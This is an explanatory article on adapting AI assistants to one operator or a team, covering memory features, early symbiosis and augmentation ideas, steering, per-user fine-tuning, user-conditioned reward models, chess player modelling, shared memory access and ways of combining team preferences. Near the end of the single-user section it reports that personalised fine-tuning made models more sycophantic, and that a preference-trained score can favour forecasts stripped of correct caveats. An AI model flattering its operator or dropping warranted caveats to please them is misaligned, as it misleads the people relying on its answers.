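# Personalising AI to one operator or team: joint performance, dependence and lock-in

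## What does it mean to personalise an AI until human and machine work as one?

Personalising an AI system means using information about a particular person or team to change how the system behaves. People do this with chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with software agents that carry out tasks on a computer, and with devices that respond to signals from the body. With enough adaptation, it could become hard to tell the human's contributions from the machine's. Engineers have hoped for something like this since about 1960.

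Suppose an analyst at an electricity company has prepared demand forecasts with the same AI assistant for a year. The assistant's files record that the analyst wants a range rather than a single figure, that "the old model" means a particular spreadsheet, and that the finance director reads only the first page. The analyst has learned that the assistant rewrites code reliably but mishandles public holidays, and so checks the weeks around Easter by hand and accepts most of the rest as it is. Both have adapted, but the analyst's adaptation is easy to overlook because no settings page displays it.

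The analyst is the *operator*, the person who directs an AI system and whose goals it should serve. A team can be a group of operators. The *user model* is whatever the system stores or infers about its operator, and it may be text, numbers or changes to the system's own parameters. *Memory* is the information that a product keeps from earlier sessions and supplies to the AI in later ones. The analyst's *mental model* is their picture of what the assistant does well, where it fails and when to trust it. *Coupling* is how closely and continuously the human's actions and the AI's depend on each other. The *composite* is the human or team and the AI, considered as one unit.

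### The model and the product around it

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates how probable each possible next word or word fragment is. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The calculation uses billions of numbers, called parameters, which the developer sets during training and then usually leaves fixed. The model on its own therefore retains nothing from one conversation to the next.

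The product does that. It comprises the chat window, the developer's standing instructions, the connections to search and other tools, and the memory store. In ChatGPT, as Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, describe it, a separate tool named "bio" stores, updates and deletes the memory entries. The product can then place those entries in the text that the model receives at the next session. So the analyst's assistant may run on exactly the same parameters as a stranger's and still behave differently. (Developers can also change the parameters for one person, which is one of several techniques of personalisation.)

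### What accumulates on each side

Real user models are fairly mundane. Dash and colleagues examined 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT histories of 80 regular users, who had obtained their records under the EU's data protection law and donated them. One entry records that the user did not know what a Gantt chart was and has learned that it is a project-management tool, and another records a fear of failure over major career decisions. The researchers classified the entries with an automated method that they checked by hand, and found psychological information in 52% of them, most often a wish or a goal.

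The product wrote nearly all the entries without being asked, and only 4% followed an explicit request to remember something. The researchers found such requests by searching for words like "remember" and "save", so they would have missed requests worded differently, but the imbalance is too large for that to explain it.

A language model compared each entry with the user's full history and rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One user who asked for "bands like Nirvana" got an entry saying that they like Nirvana. Some of the low ratings were probably too harsh, because the judging model could not see files that users had uploaded. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026), an essay on how companies market memory, calls the contents of such a record "less what you said than what a system decided you meant". Given these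 figures, that description is overstated for the wording of individual entries, but it is about right for how the product selects what to keep.

The record also changes over time. In June 2026 OpenAI introduced a memory system for ChatGPT that revises old entries to keep them relevant (Gangwar, 2026, *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*).

Evidence about the human side is more indirect. Anthropic (2026) found that conversations by people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than those of newer users. The gap was 3 points within the same narrow task, and 4 after also controlling for choice of model, type of use and country. Claude itself judged which conversations succeeded. The most obvious explanation is that people build a mental model of Claude and use it better as a result, but Anthropic acknowledges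 that people who got poor results may have left, and that early adopters may have been more skilled from the start. The comparison also concerns experience with the product, whether or not it had adapted to the user.

### Degrees of coupling

In the loosest arrangement, the operator consults the tool now and then, and only the operator does any adapting. For example, an analyst pastes in a table, asks a question and closes the window.

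An assistant with memory keeps some information from earlier exchanges, but it and the analyst still take turns, each waiting while the other writes.

Turn-taking starts to break down when an agent acts in a shared workspace. Analyst and agent change the same files, so each can affect what the other does next without sending a message. How people manage this seems to depend a good deal on experience. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from Resilient Cyber, cites an Anthropic study of Claude Code, a programming agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving its individual actions about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted more often, in roughly 9% of turns against 5%. In the chat data, long-standing users handed over whole tasks less often than newcomers and went back and forth over drafts more.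 The two results are compatible if people learn where their intervention is useful, which in chat means several rounds on a draft and in programming means leaving the agent alone until something looks wrong.

A device that shares control of movement links human and machine even more tightly. For example, a powered wheelchair may steer around a door frame while its rider pushes the joystick. The path at each instant depends on both the rider's input and the chair's. The rider has no proposal to review, and a half-second delay can spoil the result.

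An implant joins operator and machine most closely, and the operator cannot take it off at the end of the day. Electrodes in or on the nervous system record its signals, stimulate it, or do both, and a computer translates between the nervous system and the machine.

Fairclough's *A Closed-Loop Perspective on Human-Computer Symbiosis* describes a scheme that falls between the assistant and the implant. Sensors record activity from the user's brain and body, and software infers a state such as frustration and responds, perhaps by offering help. The software then checks whether the frustration fell, tries something else (such as calming music) if it did not, and records what works for this user. Fairclough expects three phases. At first the system tries generic responses, some of them inappropriate. With repetition it develops a stable model of the user's preferences. Over years it has to revise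 that model as the user gains skill, tires of old responses or ages. The user gives up some control over the interaction, and the scheme depends on bodily measurements whose reliability outside the laboratory Fairclough himself questions.

Coupling and personalisation are separate. A wheelchair with factory settings is tightly coupled to whoever sits in it, but it is not personalised to anyone. An AI assistant with ten years of notes on an analyst is highly personalised, but the coupling is loose if the analyst consults it only on Fridays. "Working as one" seems to require a fair amount of both.

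### Licklider's symbiosis

The phrase "man-computer symbiosis" comes from the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. His paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) begins with the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the wasp, and the wasp cannot eat without the tree because its larva feeds inside the fig's ovary. Licklider wanted a similarly close partnership between people and computers, with "very close coupling" between them.

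Licklider's proposal had two aims. The first was for computers to help people formulate problems, by revealing flaws in the reasoning or unexpected turns in a solution while the person was still working it out. Computers at the time solved problems that somebody had already formulated completely. The second aim was speed. Licklider imagined directing a battle with the computers of 1960. It would take a day to formulate the problem, another day with a programmer and a week's wait to get twenty feet of printed numbers, which would arrive long after the battle was over.

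Licklider also logged his own working hours in 1957. He spent about 85 per cent of his supposed thinking time getting into a position to think. In one case he needed several hours of calculation to put six experiments into comparable form, then saw the answer in a few seconds. He admitted that this was a sample of one, but it shaped the paper's division of labour. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. Computers would search, calculate, plot, simulate and test. They would also attempt some diagnosis and pattern-matching, in "a clearly secondary status".

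Licklider distinguished symbiosis from the "mechanically extended man", in which a machine only extends the human arm or eye, and from the half-automated control system, in which people do whatever the engineers failed to automate. He expected symbiosis to last only until machines outdid the human brain in most of its functions, a period that might be 10, 15 or 500 years. The paper deals mostly with one person and one computer, but it briefly discusses teams, describing large wall displays that let several operators coordinate by looking at the same picture.

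Stockman (2024), in *Generative AI and the Ethical Risks Associated with Human-Computer Symbiosis*, finds Microsoft's Copilot assistant consistent with the idea of human-computer symbiosis because it saves time on clerical work and takes requests in everyday language. Both are real similarities to the symbiosis described in the 1960 paper. However, the comparison relies on Microsoft's marketing material, and Copilot waits for a typed request, which is some way from the close, possibly continuous physical interaction that Stockman also gives as a mark of symbiosis.

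### Engelbart's augmented human

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, approached the matter from the human end. Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, asked how people already manage problems too complex for an unaided mind, and named four means:

- artefacts, the physical objects with which people handle things and symbols;
- language, the concepts and symbols into which a person divides the world;
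- methodology, the procedures and strategies for organising work on a problem;
- training, which brings the person's skill with the other three up to a useful level.

The thing to improve was the whole arrangement, a "Human using Language, Artifacts, Methodology, in which he is Trained", or H-LAM/T system for short.

Writing a memo, for example, involves planning, developing the subject, composing, producing a copy and distributing it. The writer may plan a short memo entirely in their head, but a long one needs pencil and paper from the first step. Engelbart called processes that combine thinking with tools in this way "composite", and the word applies in much the same sense here to the human and the AI together. The writer manages the individual steps through an executive capability, which consists of the habits and rules of thumb they use to decide what to do next.

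Making a low-level task easier can change how people do higher-level work. If a machine makes it easy to copy and rearrange text, the writer can start with a disorderly draft, keep more lines of thought going at once and use methods that were too laborious before. Engelbart and colleagues also tried the reverse by tying a pencil to a brick, which made writing slower, larger and more tiring. The experiment proves little, but it illustrates the suggestion that people with only brick-like pencils would have kept different records and perhaps developed different habits of thought.

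In such an arrangement, Engelbart argued, the amplified intelligence belongs to the resulting system, and the person's native intelligence does not rise at all. He attributed the effect to "synergism", in the dictionary sense of a total greater than the sum of its parts. Research on human-AI teams usually applies a more testable standard, counting *synergy* only when the human and AI together do better than either alone.

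Engelbart credited Licklider with the symbiosis phrase. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, Licklider went to ARPA, the US defence research agency, with unusual freedom to foster research on that theme. ARPA later funded Engelbart's work. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, nonetheless sees a founding split between the two men, with Licklider treating the computer as a "co-equal" teammate and Engelbart treating it as a tool. Licklider's 1960 text does not support "co-equal". He did compare the interaction to thinking with a colleague, but he was describing how tightly human and computer would have to be coupled, and he left the goals and the final judgement to people, "at least in the early years".

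Licklider and Engelbart differ more clearly in what they proposed to change. Licklider's prerequisites are almost all engineering: shared computer time, storage, programming languages and displays. Engelbart's system treats the person's concepts, methods and training as adjustable too, so the human changes along with the machine. For the analyst and the assistant, Licklider's scheme explains who does which part of the forecast, while Engelbart's explains why the analyst's habit of checking Easter is as much a part of the system as the software. Personalisation mainly adds the machine's picture of its operator, which neither man made central to his design.

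### One organism, and two ways of being stuck

In Licklider's example of symbiosis, the fig tree and the wasp remain two organisms, and he applied the word to computers only as a figure of speech. Other writers call a human and an AI a single organism, sometimes loosely, to mean that the two work well together, and sometimes literally. The literal claim needs its own criteria.

The biological comparison is also useful because it does not assume that closeness benefits both parties. Fairclough points out that a symbiosis can be mutualistic, where both partners gain, or parasitic, where one lives at the other's expense. It can also be facultative, where the partners could live apart, or obligate, where they could not. An operator who cannot part from an AI may therefore be in either a mutualistic or a parasitic relationship with it.

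*Dependence* is a state in which losing the AI leaves the person worse off, in skill or in wellbeing, than if they had never used it. If the analyst could build a forecast by hand a year ago and no longer can, an outage would reveal that the analyst has become dependent. Going back to the old, slower pace would not count as dependence, and neither does heavy use alone. One of the memory entries that Dash and colleagues print describes a user who relies on ChatGPT's advice because doctors are hard to reach and money is short. Without the AI, that person would be in a bad position, but it might be no worse than the one they were in before they used it.

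*Lock-in* occurs when leaving or replacing a system is so difficult or expensive that the operator stays with one they would not choose afresh. The analyst's skills may be intact and a rival product may be better, but the old system holds a year of notes, and starting again is tedious. Grush (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time* that a new AI usually needs a lot of input before its responses are useful. In March 2026, Google released a tool that imports memories from other assistants into Gemini as a block of text (Gaertner). This should make switching easier for an analyst whose user model is mostly text, but it will not carry across what the analyst knows about the old assistant's mistakes.

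## How is an AI system adapted to one person?

The analyst's assistant keeps its user model as text and leaves the language model itself unchanged. Most consumer products work this way, but developers also have deeper methods. They can steer the model while it generates an answer, train a small set of numbers for each user, or train a second model to predict which answers each user will like. These methods can pick up preferences that the user has never put into words. However, they store the user model as numbers, which the person it describes generally cannot read.

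### A written profile

The simplest method is to describe the user in a paragraph and put it in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. If an analyst writes that forecasts should come as a range, the method needs no other data. ChatGPT's custom instructions work this way. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes them as direct guidance from the user about what ChatGPT should know and how it should respond. A developer can also build the description from a questionnaire. *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, calls this survey-based personalisation.

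The profile is ordinary text in the user's account, so the user can read, change or delete it. But it stays the same until somebody rewrites it. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that prompts have a limited length and that a fixed description works badly when needs change quickly. The profile also covers only what users know about their own preferences and bother to write down.

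### Memory

A system with memory writes the profile itself, using only a history of ordinary use. It may condense what it keeps into a running summary, or pick out only the items that seem relevant to the current question. The profile is still mostly text, usually stored on the provider's computers, though Anthropic also offers developers a memory tool that keeps it in files on their own systems. People can usually read, correct and delete individual entries, but a summary that the software keeps rewriting is harder to control.

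Developers can also train a model to build the profile well. Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users*, had a small model write down its estimate of the user at every turn of a conversation. Training rewarded correct entries, penalised wrong or missing ones, and separately rewarded answers that suited the profile. On a test of personalised dialogue, the model's score rose from 8 to 73, about level with the much larger GPT-4o. But another language model played the users, with instructions to reveal their profiles gradually and behave consistently, which real people do less reliably.

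### Steering during generation

A language model represents each word fragment it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. A developer can take pairs of answers, one the user preferred and one they rejected, and work out how the activations differ between them. Adding some of that difference to the activations while the model writes pushes it towards the preferred kind of answer. The main data needed is a set of such pairs.

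*Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs*, from Delft University of Technology, tested steering with a separate direction for each user. The model's probabilities shifted towards the user's preferred answer in about 60% of records, the best result among the methods compared. However, with a sample of 197, the advantage of individual directions was within sampling error. Steering too strongly also ruined the text's fluency.

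Another version changes the probabilities of the next words instead of the activations, favouring continuations that score highly on a model of the user's preferences. Xie and colleagues note that this scoring takes a lot of computation, which is a problem when people expect a quick reply.

In either version, the user model is a file of numbers stored separately from the main model. The user cannot usefully read it, and can edit it only by changing the strength of the steering or recalculating the numbers from new examples. It is easy to delete because steering never altered the main model.

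### Parameters trained for one user

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, which changes its parameters. Storing a full copy of a large model for every user would be expensive, so developers usually train a small addition for each person and use the same underlying model for everyone.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used ten "soft tokens" per person. Soft tokens are lists of numbers, set by training, that go into the model alongside the words of the prompt but don't correspond to actual words. Each person's soft tokens are a weighted mixture of components shared by all users, so only the weights differ between people. The data came from PRISM, an earlier project in which 1,500 people rated chatbot answers, giving about 46 ratings each on average.

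The weights are stored in a table alongside the model. A user cannot read them and can change them only by supplying new ratings for further training. The provider can delete one person's weights, but that person's ratings also helped to train the shared components and the main model, and their influence there remains unless the provider retrains both.

### A reward model conditioned on the user

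A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a score for how good the answer is. Developers use it to train a language model or to choose between several drafts. Normally one reward model serves everybody. A user-conditioned reward model also takes the user as an input, so the same answer can get different scores for different people.

Write r(a,u) for the score of answer a for user u, leaving out the question for simplicity. The usual assumption is that

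P(u prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a,u) − r(b,u)))

The probability that a user chooses one option over another is the logistic function of the difference between their two scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 makes it 73%, and a lead of 3 makes it 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices users made as probable as possible.

*A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way to construct the score. Each answer is rated on several qualities, and the ratings are the same for everyone. An answer's score for a given user is the sum of its ratings, each multiplied by how much that user cares about the quality.

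Suppose the analyst and the finance director ask the same question about next month's demand. Answer a is short and scores 5 for brevity and 1 for detail. Answer b is longer and scores 1 for brevity and 4 for detail.

| User | Weight on brevity | Weight on detail | Score of a | Score of b | Chance of preferring a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance director | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 93% |
| Analyst | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 17% |

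The director's score for a is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2, and the other scores are calculated the same way. The two users rank the answers in opposite orders, although they agree on which is shorter and which is more detailed. If a developer pooled equal numbers of choices from both users, answer a would be chosen about 55% of the time. A reward model that did not distinguish between the users would therefore score the short answer higher for both, and the analyst would usually get the answer they like less.

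The weight a user gives to each quality of an answer can vary with context. Guan and colleagues give the example of someone who wants professional answers in a technical discussion and sympathetic ones in casual conversation. Most studies still treat a user's weights as constant, because a system that varies them is complicated to build.

The method needs either stated weights or a record of choices between answers, and it stores the user model with the reward model. Because the weighted qualities have names, a product could display the weights and let the analyst change them. Many other systems infer a list of unnamed numbers, which nobody can edit sensibly. Deleting the weights does not undo any language model training that has already used them.

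Kirk and colleagues used the same logistic formula without a separate reward model. They defined r(a,u) as a constant times the logarithm of the answer's probability under the personalised model divided by its probability under the original model. Raising a preferred answer's score therefore changes the language model directly. They also trained soft tokens for a generic user, which the system uses for new users.

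### Chess

Chess is a good place to test models of individual people because online games leave a complete record of each player's decisions. The starting point is Maia, a program that predicts the move a typical human of a given strength would make, which is often not the best move.

McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, fine-tuned separate copies of Maia for 400 players on the chess site Lichess. They trained each copy on 80% of the player's games and tested how often its top prediction matched the player's move in other games. They skipped each side's first five moves because people repeat their openings.

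| Games the player had played | General Maia | Personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

Personalisation with 1,000 games made the predictions worse, probably because the copy fitted chance patterns in a small sample. Personalisation helped when there were more games, and the gain was still growing at 40,000.

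The models could also identify players. The researchers ran all 400 models on 100 games by an unknown player and chose the one that predicted the most moves correctly. This model belonged to the right player 98% of the time. When they used only serious mistakes, the figure rose to 99%, so people's errors seem to be at least as characteristic as their good moves.

This method required 5,000 games from a player, so few people could have benefited from it. Playing that many takes around 1,000 hours, and less than 1% of Lichess players have done it. In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) reduced the requirement to about 20 games with a system called Maia4All.

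The researchers began with Maia-2, a single model that groups players into 11 rating bands. Each band has one embedding, a list of numbers the model uses to represent the sort of player it is predicting. The researchers then selected "prototype" players with long records, the same number from every band, and gave each their own embedding. They trained these embeddings together with the main model, which made it much more sensitive to differences between individuals.

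Next, they trained a second network to look at a set of moves and recognise which prototype had made them. When a new player arrives, this network finds the prototypes who play most like them, and a weighted average of those prototypes' embeddings becomes the newcomer's starting embedding. A last round of training adjusts that embedding to the newcomer's own games and leaves everything else fixed. (Fixing the rest also means that the provider can delete a newcomer's user model completely, which is not true for the prototypes.)

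With 20 games per player, Maia4All predicted 53.2% of moves correctly, against 51.3% for Maia and 51.5% for Maia-2. Fine-tuning Maia-2 without the prototype stage reached only 51.9%. With 500 games per player, Maia4All reached 53.7%, so most of the improvement came from the first 20 games. The gain from 20 games is about the same as McIlroy-Young and colleagues got from 5,000, but well short of the 5 points they got from 40,000. The two studies tested different players, so this comparison is rough.

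Tang and colleagues argue that the maximum accuracy is far below 100%, because even the same player does not always make the same move in the same position, so two percentage points may matter more than they seem to. That is a fair point, but better general models may matter more than personalisation. Hanna (2026), in *Amadeus*, cites 57.1% for the newer Maia-3 models, which predict human moves in general, although again the test positions may not be comparable.

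Maia4All's matching network could also identify the right player among 1,100 candidates 89% of the time from about 20 games, so a system that needs very little data to adapt to someone may also be able to identify them from just as little.

### What move-matching misses

Counting exact matches gives a model no credit for a move that the player could easily have made but didn't. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, therefore compared the overall mix of moves. They trained embeddings in Maia-2 for 16 leading players, including Fischer and Kasparov, then added a search that looks ahead before choosing a move.

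The search cut exact matches with the player's moves from 45.5% to 26.3%, but the model apparently played more in the player's style. The distance between their mixes of moves fell from 0.141 to 0.101, on a scale where 0 means an identical mix and 1 a completely different one. A player's own unseen games scored 0.046 on average. Sogliuzzo and colleagues warn that part of the improvement in style may come from the search and the measurement blurring the differences between moves. A practice opponent needs the right style, but an assistant that acts on the analyst's behalf needs to get the particular decision right.

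Hanna found that two ways of personalising the same base model captured different things. The study modelled eight elite chess players, including Magnus Carlsen, and kept all the games they had played against each other out of the training data. One method trained a personal embedding for each player. The other took the five most likely moves from the general model and re-ranked them to suit the player's style. Hanna then had the personal models play each other and compared the results with 1,609 real games.

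The personal embeddings brought the proportions of wins, draws and losses closer to those in real games but improved the choice of openings only a little. Re-ranking made the openings much more realistic but did not improve the proportions of wins, draws and losses. Some of the improvement in openings may come from the small number of real games for each pair. Still, "adapted to this person" could describe either model, and a single accuracy score would not show which aspects of the person's play it had captured.

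### Which version people prefer

It is harder to check whether an assistant gives answers that its operator finds good than whether a chess model plays as its player would, and many studies of personalisation use simulated users to check this. Kirk and colleagues instead invited real users, the participants in PRISM, to return two years later, and 530 people from 52 countries did.

Each participant talked to four chatbots side by side without knowing which was which. All were versions of Llama, Meta's openly available language model. The first was the standard version. The second had a written profile of the participant in its prompt, with either basic demographic facts alone or those facts and a summary of the participant's earlier preferences. The third was fine-tuned on everyone's PRISM ratings together. The fourth had the same fine-tuning and also used the participant's own soft tokens.

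When people chose between first answers from four models, they picked the individually fine-tuned model 31.8% of the time, the model trained on pooled ratings 28.5%, the standard model 22.0% and the model with a written profile 17.7%. Random choice would give each model 25%. The order was the same after a full conversation. On a 100-point scale, the individually fine-tuned model scored 5.8 points above the standard model, and the profile model scored 3.6 points below it.

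Surprisingly, people liked a model less when it was given a written profile of them, in large part because they preferred longer answers and the profile models wrote the shortest. After the researchers adjusted for length, most of this penalty disappeared from people's choices and rankings, while individual fine-tuning kept a significant advantage over the standard model. The researchers also used fairly small models and did not optimise the prompts, and they expect written profiles to work better with the most capable models. The experiment is therefore poor evidence against the memory features in ChatGPT or Claude.

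Comparing the two fine-tuned models isolates what adapting to the individual adds, which was only 1.5 points out of 100. Most of the benefit came from learning what people in general like. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already personalise a little, since the way someone phrases a question reveals something about the answer they want.

### What current assistants do

Kirk and colleagues say that the products people use, including those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, typically put information about the user in the prompt. The companies' documentation is consistent with this. OpenAI, for example, says it may add relevant details from past chats to new ones, much like custom instructions.

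According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the first version of ChatGPT's memory, launched in April 2024, wrote notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember something. In 2025 OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which draws on many past conversations. The June 2026 version should also change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026", so that ChatGPT stops recommending restaurants there after the trip.

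Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports OpenAI's own test results. Between 2025 and 2026, ChatGPT's scores rose from 67.9% to 82.8% for recalling facts about the user, from 55.3% to 71.3% for following preferences, and from 52.2% to 75.1% for keeping information current. These are large improvements, but the new system still failed to follow preferences in more than a quarter of tests.

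Depending on the plan and region, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers, and a list of sources may appear under an answer. According to OpenAI's help page, the summary can leave details out and the list may not show everything that shaped the answer. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but does not delete the original. Deleting a chat may not delete a memory that came from it. To remove a fact completely, the user has to find and delete it everywhere it appears.

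Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude can search earlier conversations and carry remembered context into new ones. Ordinary chat shares this memory with Cowork, which carries out longer tasks. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, users can see everything Claude remembers, arranged by topic, and edit or delete any of it. By default, Claude does not store sensitive subjects such as health or beliefs in its memory, but users can allow it to.

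These controls matter because people find some sources of personalisation more acceptable than others. Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate several. Methods that rely on explicit input, such as stated preferences or ratings of answers, averaged 74 out of 100, while methods that infer things without asking averaged 52.5. Chat history, the main source for product memory, scored in between. Participants found it useful but felt it gave them less control.

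### Technical limits

Most people give an AI system very little to learn from. Twenty chess games sounds like a tiny sample, but it contains about 800 decisions, and in each one the computer knows every option the player had. An analyst who talks to an assistant all week may never rate an answer. Xie and colleagues describe this as the problem of sparse feedback, and the usual remedy is to borrow from similar users, as Maia4All does with its prototypes. That works only if the new user really does resemble them. (Groups also have preferences that conflict, which is a problem for adapting an AI to a team.)

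Systems also draw wrong or poorly supported conclusions from the data they have, as with the ChatGPT entry about Nirvana. Even a correct note can do harm if the system uses it in the wrong place. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* describes models that bring personal information into answers where it is irrelevant, or keep reinforcing a preference until the user sees a narrower range of material.

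Kirk and colleagues also measured how much a profile reveals about an individual's choices. They gave GPT-4o each participant's demographics and self-description, showed it the person's four real conversations, and asked it to rank them. It picked the person's favourite 40% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite only 69% of the time, so a perfect score was unrealistic, but GPT-4o fell well short of 69% even with a well-written profile.

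It is also unclear which evidence of a person's preferences the system should use. The chatbot that participants said they preferred was often not the one they spoke to first or wrote to most, and these measures agreed in only about 30 to 39% of cases. A product that learns from engagement could therefore build quite a different user model from one that learns from ratings.

Neither necessarily measures what serves the person. Fine-tuning made the experiment's models more specific, which is probably good for users, but also more sycophantic and more likely to act like a friend, and people rewarded all three. In the formula, r(a,u) is how much the user will like an answer when they see it. If the analyst keeps choosing forecasts without caveats, the score for such forecasts will rise, even if the caveats were right.

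## How is an AI system adapted to a team?

The methods for adapting an AI to one person assume that the data reflect a single set of preferences. A team has several. For example, an analyst may want detail while the finance director wants brevity. They also know different things and have different authority. The director can overrule the analyst about what goes to the board, but should not be able to read the analyst's messages to the personnel department.

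Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, put this in a formula. Let Uᵢ(a) be how well an action a serves member i, and let wᵢ be the weight that the assistant gives that member. The assistant should choose the action with the highest total

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a)

from among the actions that the team's rules permit. Those rules might forbid the assistant to reveal a salary, or to satisfy a junior member's request at the expense of a senior member's conflicting one. With one operator the weights don't matter. With three, somebody has to set them, and the chat history does not contain the answer.

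Current models give developers little help with adapting a system to a team. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of the research, points out that the standard chat format has one "user" role. A product therefore usually has to paste everyone's messages into that role with their names attached.

### Memory and access

A user model shared by the whole team learns quickly because everyone contributes to it, but it mixes their preferences. A separate model for each member keeps the preferences apart, but each model has less data, and a correction that one member makes may never reach the others' models.

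Some recent designs therefore share only part of what they store. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) presents ShareMem, which pools reusable task experience but keeps each user's preferences separate. *AIM* (2026) describes a memory system that automatically classifies each item as private to one user or open to all. A wrong classification could expose a private item to everyone.

Two categories are also too few for information that two members of a team may see but the third may not. Collaborative Memory, a 2025 system summarised in *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026), handles such cases by recording where each memory came from and using that record to control access. *Always-On Agents* (2026) proposes a sensible rule that saving something to shared memory may keep or narrow its audience but must never silently widen it.

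Claude Tag, Anthropic's product for teams, joins the workplace chat program Slack as a team member. Quartz (2026) reported its launch in June 2026. Its memory is tied to the workspace and its channels instead of to individual people. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works*, what Claude learns in public channels goes into a memory it can use in any channel in the workspace. In a private channel, Claude can use that memory but saves new entries to the channel's own memory. An administrator decides which tools and accounts Claude can use in each channel.

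### Whose instruction prevails

Anyone in a Claude Tag channel can redirect a running task, even one that somebody else started, so an intern has the same power to steer it as a director. This is convenient when colleagues agree, but those who disagree can redirect the same task in conflicting ways.

The alternative is to tell the assistant how much authority each team member has. Yang, Zhu and colleagues gave 26 models conflicting instructions from simulated employees with stated levels of authority, and scored how well each model chose which to follow. The score, out of 100, penalises both accepting a wrong instruction and refusing a right one. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 97, and GPT-5.4 scored 74. GPT-5.6 Sol also carried out instructions less accurately when the employees conflicted (87%) than when they agreed (94%). Real teams may be harder to handle, since their members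 often haven't agreed who decides what.

When no rule settles a conflict between instructions, an arbitrary factor such as their order may settle it. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested 14 openly available models and found that the models followed the first of two conflicting lines in the same message between 72% and 95% of the time. When the lines came in separate messages, the models followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time. A product that pastes a team's requests into one message may therefore favour whoever wrote first.

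### Combining preferences

Team members who prefer different styles often don't need to compromise, because the assistant can send the analyst a table and the director a summary. Disagreements are harder to resolve when the team needs a single result.

Suppose the analyst, the finance director and an operations manager must choose one format for the forecast that goes to the board. Each scores the options out of 10.

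| Member | Table | Chart | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Finance director | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Operations manager | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Average | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 |

Voting on each pair of formats gives no consistent ranking. The analyst and the director prefer the table to the chart, and the analyst and the operations manager prefer the chart to the summary. Those two results would imply that the table ranks above the summary, but the director and the operations manager prefer the summary to the table. However the assistant ranks the three formats, a majority will disagree with the order of at least one pair.

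This is a Condorcet cycle. If three people each ranked three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 6%, would produce one. Cycles should therefore be uncommon in a small team, but they become more likely as the number of options grows.

A reward model cannot represent a cycle, because the table would have to score higher than the chart, the chart higher than the summary, and the summary higher than the table. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can match the majority on every pair if and only if the majority's preferences contain no cycle.

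Developers can still train one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, under ideal conditions, fitting the usual logistic formula to everyone's choices ranks the options by their Borda score, which is the average chance that a person prefers an option to a randomly drawn alternative. Here two of the three members prefer the table to the chart and one prefers it to the summary, so the table's score is the average of 2/3 and 1/3, or 1/2. The chart and the summary also score 1/2. Training on three equal scores leaves the relative chances of the three formats unchanged, so the assistant would keep favouring whichever format it favoured before.

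When there is no cycle, Borda scoring tends to pick the option that everyone finds acceptable, which may be bland. Some developers first reduce the choices on each pair to a majority verdict. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many pairs they win. In the example, each format wins one, so they tie again.

Averaging the scores makes the summary the winner, because the operations manager likes it almost as much as the chart. But averaging treats one person's 10 as equal to another's, and people can gain by exaggerating. If the operations manager gave the summary 1 instead of 9, its average would fall to 3.7 and the chart, the manager's favourite, would tie for first place.

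Giving priority by role is simpler, but if the director's preference always wins, the board gets a summary and the other two members' views have no effect. A team could instead divide authority by subject, so that the analyst chooses the forecasting method and the director decides on the presentation. Yang, Zhu and colleagues recommend basing authority on explicit rules that people can inspect, and letting users contest the assistant's decisions.

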